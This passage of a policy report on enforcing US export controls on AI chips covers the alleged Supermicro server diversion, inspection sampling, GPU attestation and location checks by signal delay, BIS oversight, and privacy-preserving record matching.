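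A network search helps more than a blacklist in finding a shell company's replacement, because the new company may keep the old one's accountant, phone number or warehouse. A careful smuggler will change these too, but finding a new bank and a new forwarder for every company takes time and involves more people who could talk. The search should continue for a while after a shell closes, and any company that takes over its address or bank account should get a call before its first order ships.

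Scoring can also be unfair to honest start-ups and project companies, which have no history to show. Foreign ownership is a poor sign because many honest companies are foreign-owned too. A sign can multiply the odds of smuggling by at most one divided by the share of honest companies that have it. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnic Chinese, so even if every smuggler there had a Chinese name, the name would raise the odds by only about a third. Grunewald and Aird thought smuggling would be somewhat easier where many people speak Chinese, but said they had no other reason to think Chinese speakers were more likely to smuggle. Whatever the score, sellers still have to ask whether a buyer's parent has its headquarters in China.

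Letting firms prove that they exist, as Ecuador did, would also work for chip buyers, but publishing a list of suspects would warn smugglers and could ruin an honest start-up. A private letter stating the reasons for suspicion would be better. Those reasons are easier to give when the score multiplies three factors than when it comes from hundreds of decision trees, and Mahajan and colleagues found that inspectors also needed an explanation to build a case. An honest company can answer the letter by showing its servers, but someone has to visit to check them, and according to CSIS, BIS analysts were already identifying more companies than the bureau's agents had time to inspect.

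## Inspecting and counting the chips after delivery

An inspection can fail even when staff visit the site and count the servers. In August 2025, the compliance team of the US server maker Supermicro recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's three warehouses in Southeast Asia. US prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the warehouses held non-working replicas.

### The Supermicro audits

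On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company, called Company-1 in the indictment, allegedly claimed to be the end user, then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

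Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a text message that Liaw allegedly sent to an executive at Company-1: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1 grew, and that Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Supermicro for an audit in late 2024. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

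The August 2025 audit was supposed to be stricter. Prosecutors say Sun planned for about 100 people to stage the replicas. One auditor was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and KEYT reports that Sun gave this auditor photos and videos of the staged servers. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days.

In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods reached the authorised user and are still there. The day before, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas and changed their serial-number labels while surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under a false identity. It is unclear whether the officer believed him.

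### Sun's guilty plea

Sun has since pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court filing that disclosed his plea was dated 9 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which is hard to reconcile with the October reports unless it refers to a later document. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

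The March indictment had charged Sun with only the first three counts. His plea makes the account of staged inspections much more credible, but admitting to a conspiracy does not confirm every figure in the indictment or establish the guilt of the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang is still at large. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York cautions in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that readers should treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

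Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies. In August 2026, the company said a review led by independent board members had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*. The review concerned what managers knew, so it does not explain why the August 2025 count failed.

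### Changes that would have exposed the replicas

If the allegations are right, each weakness in the audits had a fairly simple remedy.

| Alleged weakness | Change to the audit |
|---|---|
| An auditor received photos and videos | The auditor goes to the warehouse and chooses which machines to examine |
| The replicas had serial-number labels | The auditor switches on a sample and tests the GPUs |
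| The organisers had time to bring in about 100 people | The auditor gives a day's notice, or none |
| A sales-side manager arranged the auditor | Somebody with no stake in the sale assigns the auditor |
| The buyer supplied false leases | The auditor asks the landlord directly |

The total was also worth questioning. At the price that Earthmade's owner allegedly paid for H100 servers, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900. Even at twice that price, it would buy about 4,400, more than double the number that Supermicro's team recorded. The audit may have covered only some of the orders, and Company-1 may have bought more after August. But an auditor who calculates the expected number of servers beforehand can ask where the rest are.

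An auditor could also have asked why a company that claimed to use the servers itself was keeping so many of them in warehouses. If the 2,107 machines had been working H100 servers, running and cooling them would have taken about 30 MW. A buyer with a data hall that large should have been able to show an electricity contract and an installation schedule.

Numbered seals would have made it harder to use the same replicas twice. Suppose the August auditors had put a tamper-evident seal on each machine, photographed it next to the serial number, and sent BIS a list of the seals and serial numbers. In December, the serial number on a relabeled machine would not have matched its seal. IAEA inspectors use seals on nuclear material for much the same reason. Inspectors would still need another way to check that a server is real, because a seal only shows whether somebody has changed what an earlier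 inspector recorded.

### How many servers to check

Testing every server is rarely practical, so an auditor tests a random sample. Let *f* be the share of machines that are false and *r* the probability that a check recognises a false machine. If the auditor checks *n* machines, the probability of finding at least one false one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fr*)ⁿ

If 10% of the machines are false and a check always detects a false one, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 29 checks (1 − 0.9²⁹). If a check detects only one false machine in five, that chance falls to about 44% (1 − 0.98²⁹), and the auditor would need 149 checks to bring it back to 95%.

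The number of servers in a warehouse hardly affects how many the auditor needs to check, unless the warehouse is small. Twenty-nine checks work about as well for 2,107 servers as for 20,000. For a small site, the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary because it assumes the auditor could pick the same machine twice. At a site with 64 servers, six of them false, checking 25 different machines is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one false server, whereas the formula gives 31.

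The auditor has to check many more machines to find rare fakes. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs 299 perfect checks if 1% of the machines are fake, and about 2,000 if only one of the 2,107 is. The sample size therefore depends on how much diversion the auditor is willing to miss.

A small sample would have been enough to detect the replicas in the Supermicro warehouses, provided the auditors could recognise them. Gerut describes hundreds of replicas, while the Department of Justice refers to thousands. If 300 of the 2,107 machines were replicas and the auditors recognised every replica they checked, 20 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all the machines were replicas, one check would have been enough. If the auditors had no way of recognising a replica (*r* = 0), checking all 2,107 machines would not have revealed any.

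The formula also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when the replicas were all made the same way. An inspector who can't recognise the first will probably not recognise the twentieth. Suppose one inspector in five can spot this kind of replica every time and the others never can. If 10% of the machines are replicas and one inspector checks 29 machines, the chance of finding a replica is about 19%. Using a different test would be better than having the same inspector check more machines, which can never raise the chance above 20%.

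The auditor should pick a random sample of serial numbers from the seller's records and ask to see those machines, which can reveal both fake and missing servers. A sample picked from the warehouse floor can reveal only fakes, because it can't include servers that aren't there. The auditor should pick the sample after arriving, because a buyer who knows it in advance needs only 29 real servers to pass the inspection.

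### Reading labels and testing chips

Reading a label takes seconds and can reveal a serial number that the seller never issued, the same number on two machines, or a server that another customer was supposed to receive. It does not detect replicas if somebody has copied the right numbers onto them.

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can prove their identity electronically. Each contains a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The manufacturer also issues a certificate with a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. The test has four steps:

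1. The auditor generates a new random number and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The auditor looks up the certified GPU in the seller's records to see whether this buyer should have it.

A replica has no key, so it fails. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, because the auditor uses a new number each time.

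| Check | What could still pass |
|---|---|
| Read the label on the box or chassis | A replica with a copied label |
| Open the chassis and look at the boards | A good replica, or real boards that no longer work |
| Switch the server on and read its electronic serial numbers | A small computer that reports copied numbers |
| Have each GPU sign a random number | A machine connected to a genuine GPU elsewhere |
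| Repeat the signature test with the outside network disconnected | Genuine GPUs that the buyer has borrowed for the visit |

Step 4 detects most borrowed machines, because their serial numbers belong to a different sale. A buyer with several sites could still move its own remaining servers between them, so auditors should visit the sites on the same day or compare serial numbers afterward. They should also test all eight GPUs in each chosen server, because a diverter could otherwise leave one in each and remove the other seven.

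The signature test is easy in a running data hall, where a technician can start it from a keyboard. In a warehouse, somebody has to unpack each server and connect it to a strong enough power supply. If that takes 20 minutes per server, 29 servers take nearly ten hours, or about two and a half hours if the auditor tests four at a time. Reading 149 labels at a minute each also takes about two and a half hours. Reading labels is less work, but 149 are enough only if each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of catching a fake, which isn't the case when the copies are uniform.

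### Checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, across everything it controls. One export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If that officer managed two site visits a week, the region would get about 100 a year. Grunewald thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

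Some visits, like the one to Megaspeed in June 2025, follow a specific suspicion. Commerce investigators had begun looking into the company in 2024, after the department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Such visits make good use of scarce inspectors, but random visits are still needed to estimate how common diversion is.

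In June 2026, the Commerce Department's independent inspector general published an audit of BIS's post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that the inspector general found that supervision was weak and that BIS managers did not consistently make sure that staff carried out the verifications, or that anyone reviewed and approved the completed ones on time. BIS verifies less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

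Checking a small percentage of items can be enough to detect violations. If 1% of items are in the wrong place, 299 perfectly accurate checks on a random sample have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether there are 30,000 items or three million. The percentage matters less than whether BIS selects some checks at random, finishes them and acts on them. If an inspector finds an empty rack and nobody reads the report, the check is no more useful than one that missed the problem.

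The inspector general recommended that supervisors follow each verification from approval to closure, open investigations when the results warrant them, and report regularly to the bureau's leaders on overdue cases. BIS agreed. These improvements cost little because they get more from visits that BIS already makes.

The audit did not cover Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan, where the servers in the main smuggling cases were supposed to be, so it provides little evidence of how well BIS checks the usual diversion routes. It is more relevant to the Nvidia chips that the United States now licenses for sale to Chinese companies. BIS has a declared location for those chips, but an inspector also needs to find out who is using them.

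### Accredited private auditors

IAPS, the think tank that published the 2023 smuggling forecast, proposes private auditors to make up for BIS's lack of staff. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited firm, which might be a large accounting company, an inspection company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or a new specialist. BIS would approve the firm's audit plan, receive reports of possible violations, and penalise the firm if it did not follow the plan. BIS could make the audits a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who agreed to them.

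For AI chips, an auditor would make random visits to data centres, compare the number of servers with the records, and examine a few closely. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if sites with more chips get more visits. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of what the chips cost.

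At 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, these figures imply a cost of about $3,000 per inspection. That might cover an inspector's flight and a day or two of work, but is unlikely to cover a team unpacking servers in a warehouse. The percentage implies a price of $50,000 per chip, which is plausible for recent models. At Earthmade's alleged price of about $35,000 per GPU, the share would be 0.007%.

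In a simple model, a site has a 95% chance of at least one visit in six months if its chance in any one month is about 39%, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. At that rate, the 70 inspections a month can cover about 178 equal sites, with about 5,600 chips each. If the million chips were spread over 1,000 sites instead, the same coverage would need about 393 inspections a month and cost about $14 million a year. That is only 0.03% of a $50 billion purchase, so the proposal would be affordable even if there were several times as many sites as IAPS estimated.

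The 95% applies to an average chip, but a smuggler's chips may be at a site that is inspected less often. If visits are proportional to the number of chips, a site with 64 servers gets about a tenth as many visits as one with 5,600 chips, and has only about a 20% chance of a visit within six months. A smuggler could therefore reduce the chance of inspection by dividing purchases among small sites. BIS could prevent this by setting a minimum inspection rate for small sites and new buyers, at some extra cost.

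Inspectors also have to notice the diversion when they visit. In the example with 178 sites, if an inspector notices only one diversion in five, and visits are independent, the probability of detection within six months falls from 95% to about 39%. The allegations about the Supermicro warehouses suggest that repeated visits there would not have been independent, because the same replicas could have been ready for each one. Unannounced inspections, which IAPS chose, deal with part of this problem, and the signature test would deal with much of the rest.

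Six months is too long to stop a single shipment. The first Keelung servers allegedly left Taiwan within a month of delivery, and Supermicro's stricter audit of Company-1 came about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. Audits would therefore mostly prevent later orders. Company-1 bought $99.7 million from Supermicro in fiscal 2024, which already made it the 11th-largest customer. A sound audit at the end of that year could have prevented most of the $2.5 billion.

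### When buyers hire their own auditors

Under the IAPS proposal, the importer would hire the auditor. An auditor that reports a violation would probably lose that customer, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. BIS accreditation gives it a reason to report them, because a firm that BIS removes from the list loses all its export-audit customers at once. Which incentive is stronger depends on how likely BIS is to detect a poor audit.

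The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to have their emissions audited, and they chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

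Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. Servers are also harder to recheck than smokestacks, because a server may have moved before a second team arrives. Still, the ordinary system in Gujarat was close to what IAPS proposes, with companies paying their own officially approved auditors.

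The Supermicro allegations raise a similar concern, although those auditors worked for the seller. A seller loses revenue if its compliance team finds that a large customer is a shell or front company. Supermicro had run an in-house export control programme since 2006, when it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting goods to Iran. According to Gerut, those goods went through a distributor in Dubai. The programme led to holds on Company-1's orders, but a manager who wanted the sales could allegedly influence who did the audit.

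IAPS could adopt most of the Gujarat changes fairly easily. Buyers would pay a fee into a fund, BIS would assign an accredited firm at random, and BIS staff or a second firm would repeat some inspections soon afterward. If an auditor wrongly passes ten sites in a year and BIS repeats 5% of inspections at random, BIS has a 40% chance of revisiting at least one of those ten sites. Repeating 20% raises the chance to 89%, and the additional 168 visits per million chips would cost about $500,000 at IAPS's rate. The repeat visits would need a better test than the original ones, or the second inspector could make the same mistake.

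Random assignment would reduce the competition that IAPS wants, since auditors could no longer win customers by charging less. But buyers have little reason to choose the auditor that is best at detecting diversion, so competition for their business may reward qualities other than accuracy. Auditors could instead compete on price and accuracy for contracts with the fund.

The fund would also need staff. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start its programme in two to five months, and that 6 to 14 could run it. These estimates assume that buyers hire their own auditors, so assigning auditors and repeating inspections would need more staff.

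### Locating chips by signal delay

Chips that can sign a random number can also give evidence of where they are. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the number over the internet and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

*d* = 200 × (*t* − *s*) / 2

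kilometres, where *s* is the time the chip needs to sign. If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign and the answer arrives after 7, the chip is at most 500 km away by fibre. To be safe against faster links such as microwave radio, the verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 750 km.

Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur. A signal cannot travel there and back in less than 25 milliseconds, so a GPU in Shanghai could not answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 7 milliseconds. Forwarding the messages through a computer in Malaysia would not help because it would make the journey longer. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract its private key and put it in a machine in Malaysia, and manufacturers design the chips to make extracting the key very difficult.

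A slow answer is weaker evidence, because a GPU in Malaysia may take 40 milliseconds to answer if its traffic takes a detour or the network is busy. The verifier should therefore repeat the measurement and use the fastest answer. More landmarks in the same region also help. If a GPU that is supposed to be in Malaysia always answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur slowly but once answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 3 milliseconds, it is not in Malaysia.

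The method is best at distinguishing countries that are far apart. Johor and Singapore are separated by about a kilometre of water, which is too little to affect the delay measurably. Mainland China is about 130 km from Taiwan at the nearest point, a round trip of 1.3 milliseconds by fibre, and a small error in *s* could hide that. Vietnam is also difficult because it borders China. For chips in Taiwan or Vietnam, the delay can rule out distant Chinese cities but not nearby ones.

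Avellar describes signal delay as a relatively cheap way to locate chips in near real time, using identity functions already present in them. She contrasts it with in-person inspections, which are effective but expensive, and video inspections, which are cheaper but easier to stage. A dishonest operator could even generate the video with AI, though the photos and videos in the Supermicro case suggest that ordinary recordings can be enough to deceive an auditor. A live video call in which the auditor chooses the machines and has them sign random numbers would be harder to fake.

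Avellar notes that delay measurements give limited visibility while chips are being shipped or stored, because a GPU that is switched off cannot respond. The Keelung servers could have left Taiwan before anyone turned them on, and boxed machines at Company-1's warehouses would not have responded whether they were real or not. A diverter can also prevent a GPU in China from responding by disconnecting it from the outside network. The verifier would learn that the chip had stopped responding, or had never started, but not where it was.

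If the buyer has to connect each GPU by a certain date, a GPU that fails to connect still gives the auditor useful information. Many late GPUs would belong to honest companies with unfinished data centres. These companies could ask for an extension, and the auditor could visit the warehouse before granting it. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, centres on location verification of this general kind.

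Combining the methods lets auditors focus their inspections on fewer sites. In the example with 178 sites, suppose all the GPUs at 140 of them respond quickly from the right area. If auditors keep ten of their 70 monthly inspections for random visits to those sites, they have 60 for the other 38, or more than one visit per site every month. The random visits are needed in case somebody has extracted a key, and because a signal delay cannot show who is using the chips.

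A signal-delay check has to start from the seller's list of serial numbers. If the buyer supplied the list, it could leave out the GPUs it had sent to China, and every GPU still on the list would respond on time.

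## Sharing the records and requiring reports

Nvidia and the server makers have that list of serial numbers. Other companies and agencies hold the other records an analyst would need to match sales with deliveries, and most have a reason not to share them.

| Record | Who holds it | Who would need it for matching | What stops it moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU serial numbers and direct customers | Designer, such as Nvidia | BIS, server makers | Commercial secrecy, no routine duty to report |
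| Which GPUs went into which server | Server maker | BIS, auditors | Contracts, and competition law if rivals would see it |
| Resellers and end customers | Distributor | Designer, BIS | Fear that the supplier will sell to the customer directly |
| Waybills, scans and receipts | Carrier or forwarder | Seller, BIS | Client confidentiality, no duty to report a missing receipt |
| Payments | Bank | BIS, financial investigators | Bank secrecy |
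| Export and import declarations | Customs services | BIS and partner governments | Confidentiality laws on both sides of the border |
| Licence applications | BIS | Foreign customs services | US export control law |
| Owners and directors | Company register | Sellers, BIS | In many places only officials can see the owners |
| Installed chips and their users | Data centre | BIS, the host government | Confidentiality agreements with customers |

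BIS can already demand many of these records. US rules require companies to keep documents on controlled exports for five years and produce them when BIS asks, and BIS has asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. But BIS usually makes such a request because it already suspects someone. Monthly matching requires the same records from every company, including those not under suspicion, so it depends on either a standing duty to report or widespread voluntary cooperation.

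### What confidentiality law forbids and permits

US export declarations are confidential by law. The government cannot publish one company's filings or show them to a competitor, but agencies that enforce export controls can use them. The Commerce Department can give them to anyone else, including a foreign government, only if it decides that keeping them secret would be against the national interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 similarly requires BIS to withhold licence applications from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest, though congressional committees can ask to see them.

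Both laws apply to Malaysia's request for a list of chip importers, but neither rules it out. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia wants the names so that it can create records in a public registry and monitor whether the equipment is later shipped elsewhere. Commerce could more easily justify giving Malaysian customs officers a confidential list than one that would become public. The laws bind the US government, not Nvidia, which can name its customers unless its contracts prevent it. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on Lowyat.NET, notes that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged the company to do so.

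Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's FinCEN office and may not tell the customer or a supplier that they have done so. A voluntary scheme lets them share information with other banks about suspected money laundering. FinCEN and BIS have also given banks a code phrase to include in reports of suspected export control evasion, so that investigators can search for those reports. A bank could have reported the shipping companies' payments to Earthmade without any knowledge of GPUs. In Singapore and Malaysia, banking law forbids banks from disclosing a customer's affairs, with exceptions for criminal investigations and for customers who consent. A seller can make the buyer's consent a condition of sale.

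Competition law restricts what rival sellers can tell each other. If Dell and Supermicro exchanged lists of customers, quantities and prices, they could use them to divide the market, and a court might treat the exchange itself as unlawful. Each company can send its list to the government, and probably also to an independent body that returns only a warning, such as "this buyer has ordered more servers than its data center can run". Companies have become less sure that they can use an independent body, because in 2023 the US antitrust agencies withdrew guidance that had described some exchanges as safe. A rule requiring the reports would remove most of the doubt, since the companies would no longer be agreeing among themselves to share anything.

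Data protection law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, so it does not cover a server's serial number or the name of a limited company. It does cover the name of the warehouse clerk who signed for the delivery, so a company sending the record to the United States must either have one of several legal grounds for including that name or leave it out. Singapore's equivalent law largely exempts business contact details. China's Data Security Law is a real barrier, because it forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency without Chinese approval. A data centre in Shanghai could not lawfully confirm to BIS that it had a particular rack without that approval.

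### BIS's own data and budget

BIS can search export declarations, its own licence files and the results of its end-use checks, but these cover shipments from the United States much better than shipments from the factories in Taiwan and Mexico. The November rule fills part of the gap through its licence applications and the reports it requires on exempt American-headquartered buyers. These will show BIS who is buying new chips in Malaysia, which is roughly the list Johari wants. To learn who bought the chips that arrived before 19 November, BIS will have to ask the sellers.

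BIS may not be able to make use of the extra records, given the outdated tools that CSIS described. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress for $303 million for the bureau, up from $191 million the year before, and Congress provided $235 million. The $25 million a year that CSIS wanted for better technology and staff would take up about a tenth of that. The same budget pays for licensing officers, who now have five more countries' applications to read, and for the agents who make site visits.

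### What partner governments can supply

When two governments investigate the same trade separately, one may lack records held abroad, as Singapore did. Its police and customs began investigating in February 2025 after an anonymous tip and soon found that the servers had gone on to Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told reporters, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. He asked the United States for records because the suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, were American, and he asked Malaysia for records of where the servers went next.

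The United States and Singapore were both investigating Megaspeed. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, about four months into Singapore's own investigation, when BIS came to check Megaspeed's equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over possible false declarations about server purchases. They returned her passport and she left. American records might not have changed that decision, but the ministry had made repeated requests about Supermicro to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 and received limited help, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*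 Supermicro says it engaged with every request from Singapore.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that the two governments were working out a mechanism for sharing information "where America can do its own enforcement", as quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly making false statements about who would receive servers. A signed end-user statement is therefore useful even if it is false, because the country where the buyer signed it may have its own crime to investigate.

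Companies that need a Malaysian permit to move American AI chips out of the country must also give the government 30 days' notice, but Malaysia requires no licence to import the chips. Data centres don't have to say who their users are either, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia therefore has a record of the chips that companies asked permission to take out, but no list of imported chips to compare it with.

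A planned law would supply part of the missing list. Data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, though only for GPUs that US controls cover, Johari explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. If customs recorded controlled GPUs on arrival, an official could then subtract the permitted exports from the imports and compare the result with what data centres declare:

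*missing* = imports − permitted exports − declared by data centres − held by registered dealers

If 100,000 GPUs were imported, 20,000 exported under permit, 70,000 declared and 4,000 held in dealers' warehouses, 6,000 would need an explanation. With serial numbers rather than just counts, the official could identify which GPUs were missing and who imported them.

Taiwan already requires a licence to export strategic high-tech goods, and its customs officers stopped the last 56 Keelung servers by asking for that licence. Taiwan still issues import certificates and delivery verification certificates, the two documents that BIS dropped in 2015, so it could certify the arrival of American chips without a new law. These certificates would not have helped in Keelung, where the alleged diversion came after delivery.

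Harithas's CSIS proposal includes regional units through which the United States and its partners would cooperate on enforcement. Such a unit would be useful even without a shared database. An American officer could ask a Malaysian colleague whether any of 64 serial numbers had appeared on an export permit, and a yes or no would often be enough, so the colleague would not have to hand over the whole file. Washington would also need to answer its partners' questions, because Singapore has little reason to reply quickly if its own requests go unanswered for a year.

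### Comparing records without handing them over

Some objections to sharing concern information in the records that the check doesn't need. For example, a distributor may be willing to have its deliveries checked but not to reveal its customers. Cryptographers have developed several ways to compare two lists without showing them to anyone.

The simplest method uses a hash, a formula that turns a serial number into a string of characters and cannot be run backwards. The same serial number always gives the same hash, so a distributor and a data centre could each hash their lists and compare the results. But serial numbers are easy to guess. If they have 13 digits, there are 10 trillion possibilities. A good gaming graphics card can calculate around 10 billion hashes a second with common formulas, so it could recover the whole list in about 17 minutes by trying every number. If the first six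 digits stand for the factory and the week, and the attacker knows them, trying every combination of the other seven takes about a thousandth of a second. Adding a long secret key to each number before hashing stops outsiders from guessing, but all participants need the same key, so any of them could still recover the others' serial numbers this way.

Private set intersection avoids this by giving each side a secret of its own. In one common version:

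1. The distributor converts each serial number into a number *h* with a public formula, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the result to the data centre.
2. The data centre raises each result to its own secret power *b* and returns the list in the same order.
3. The data centre converts its own serial numbers in the same way, raises them to the power *b*, shuffles them and sends them over. The distributor raises these to the power *a*.
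4. The distributor now has two lists of numbers of the form *hᵃᵇ*. An entry that appears in both is a server that one side sold and the other received.

Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. A toy example with the prime 23 shows why the lists match. Suppose *h* is 4, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. The distributor calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18, which the data centre raises to the power 5, leaving 3. In the other direction, the data centre calculates 4⁵ and sends the remainder, 12, which the distributor raises to the power 3, also leaving 3.

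If 60 of the distributor's 64 servers match, the distributor learns which four are missing and how many other machines the data centre has confirmed, but not which ones. The calculation would take minutes even for a million GPUs. A dishonest distributor could still add a competitor's likely serial numbers to its own list to see which of them the data centre holds. The manufacturer can prevent this by digitally signing each serial number it sells, so that the software rejects any number the distributor cannot show it bought. The result also has to reach BIS, because a distributor that took part in the diversion would not report the four missing servers.

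Besides comparing lists, secure multiparty computation can let distributors check whether a buyer's total orders are too high without telling each other what they sold. Suppose a buyer whose hall can run 70 servers orders 32 from each of four distributors. Each distributor splits its 32 into three random numbers whose sum ends in 032, and sends one number to each of three computers run by different organisations.

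| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor A | 417 | 905 | 710 | 32 |
| Distributor B | 268 | 133 | 631 | 32 |
| Distributor C | 850 | 574 | 608 | 32 |
| Distributor D | 96 | 742 | 194 | 32 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 631 | 354 | 143 | 128 |

Each computer sees four random numbers and publishes only their total. Together the three totals give 128, without revealing what any one distributor sold. Addition is fast because the computers work separately. Checking whether the total exceeds 70 without revealing the total takes much longer, because the computers have to exchange messages during the calculation. Matching millions of invoices requires a great many such comparisons.

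Estonia's tax authority tried this on a large scale. It estimated that the country was losing more than €220 million a year to VAT avoidance, and parliament passed a law requiring companies to report their invoices. The president vetoed it in 2013, partly because of what it would reveal about the companies' business. Dan Bogdanov and colleagues then built a prototype, described in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System Based on Secure Multi-party Computation* (2015). Companies would split their invoices among three computers, which would compare sellers' records with buyers' and identify firms that looked risky. The tax authority would see the results but not the invoices. The researchers estimated that processing one month of the whole country's invoices would take about ten days.

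Computing time should not prevent this for chips, because ten days would fit into a monthly cycle and AI servers produce far fewer invoices than an entire economy. Estonia did not adopt the system, however. It solved the political problem more easily than the cryptography would have by voting again in 2014, this time on a revised law with a reporting threshold. Under that law, companies report their invoices to the tax authority in the ordinary way, for any trading partner with whom they do at least €1,000 of business in the month.

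For chips, encrypted matching is probably most useful between competing sellers, who cannot lawfully read each other's files. BIS has the power to read those files, and an investigator with the invoice can notice details that a yes-or-no match result leaves out, such as a quotation presented as a lease.

Encryption does not prevent false records, and it can make them harder to catch because nobody looks at the entries. Flying Tiger took delivery of 130 servers, so private set intersection would have reported 130 matches. Companies could partly address this by publishing a fingerprint of their ledgers at the end of every month, made by hashing the ledger with a long random number. The fingerprint does not reveal the ledger's contents, but if an inspector later asks for the ledger, the company has to produce the version it used at the time, although it could have written that version to deceive.

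### Ways to make reporting compulsory

The US government could require delivery reports in several ways, which differ mainly in which sales they reach.

| Route | Who would have to report | Sales it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in export licences | The licensed exporter | Licensed shipments, now including most of those to Malaysia and Singapore | Domestic sales, and exports that need no licence |
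| A BIS regulation | Designers, server makers, distributors and carriers | Potentially all controlled chips, including resale abroad | Hard to enforce against small foreign resellers |
| A register of chip ownership | Both parties to every sale | Every resale for the life of the chip | Owners who are willing to disappear |
| The Chip Security Act | Companies that export the chips | Exported chips | A company that does not look has little to report |

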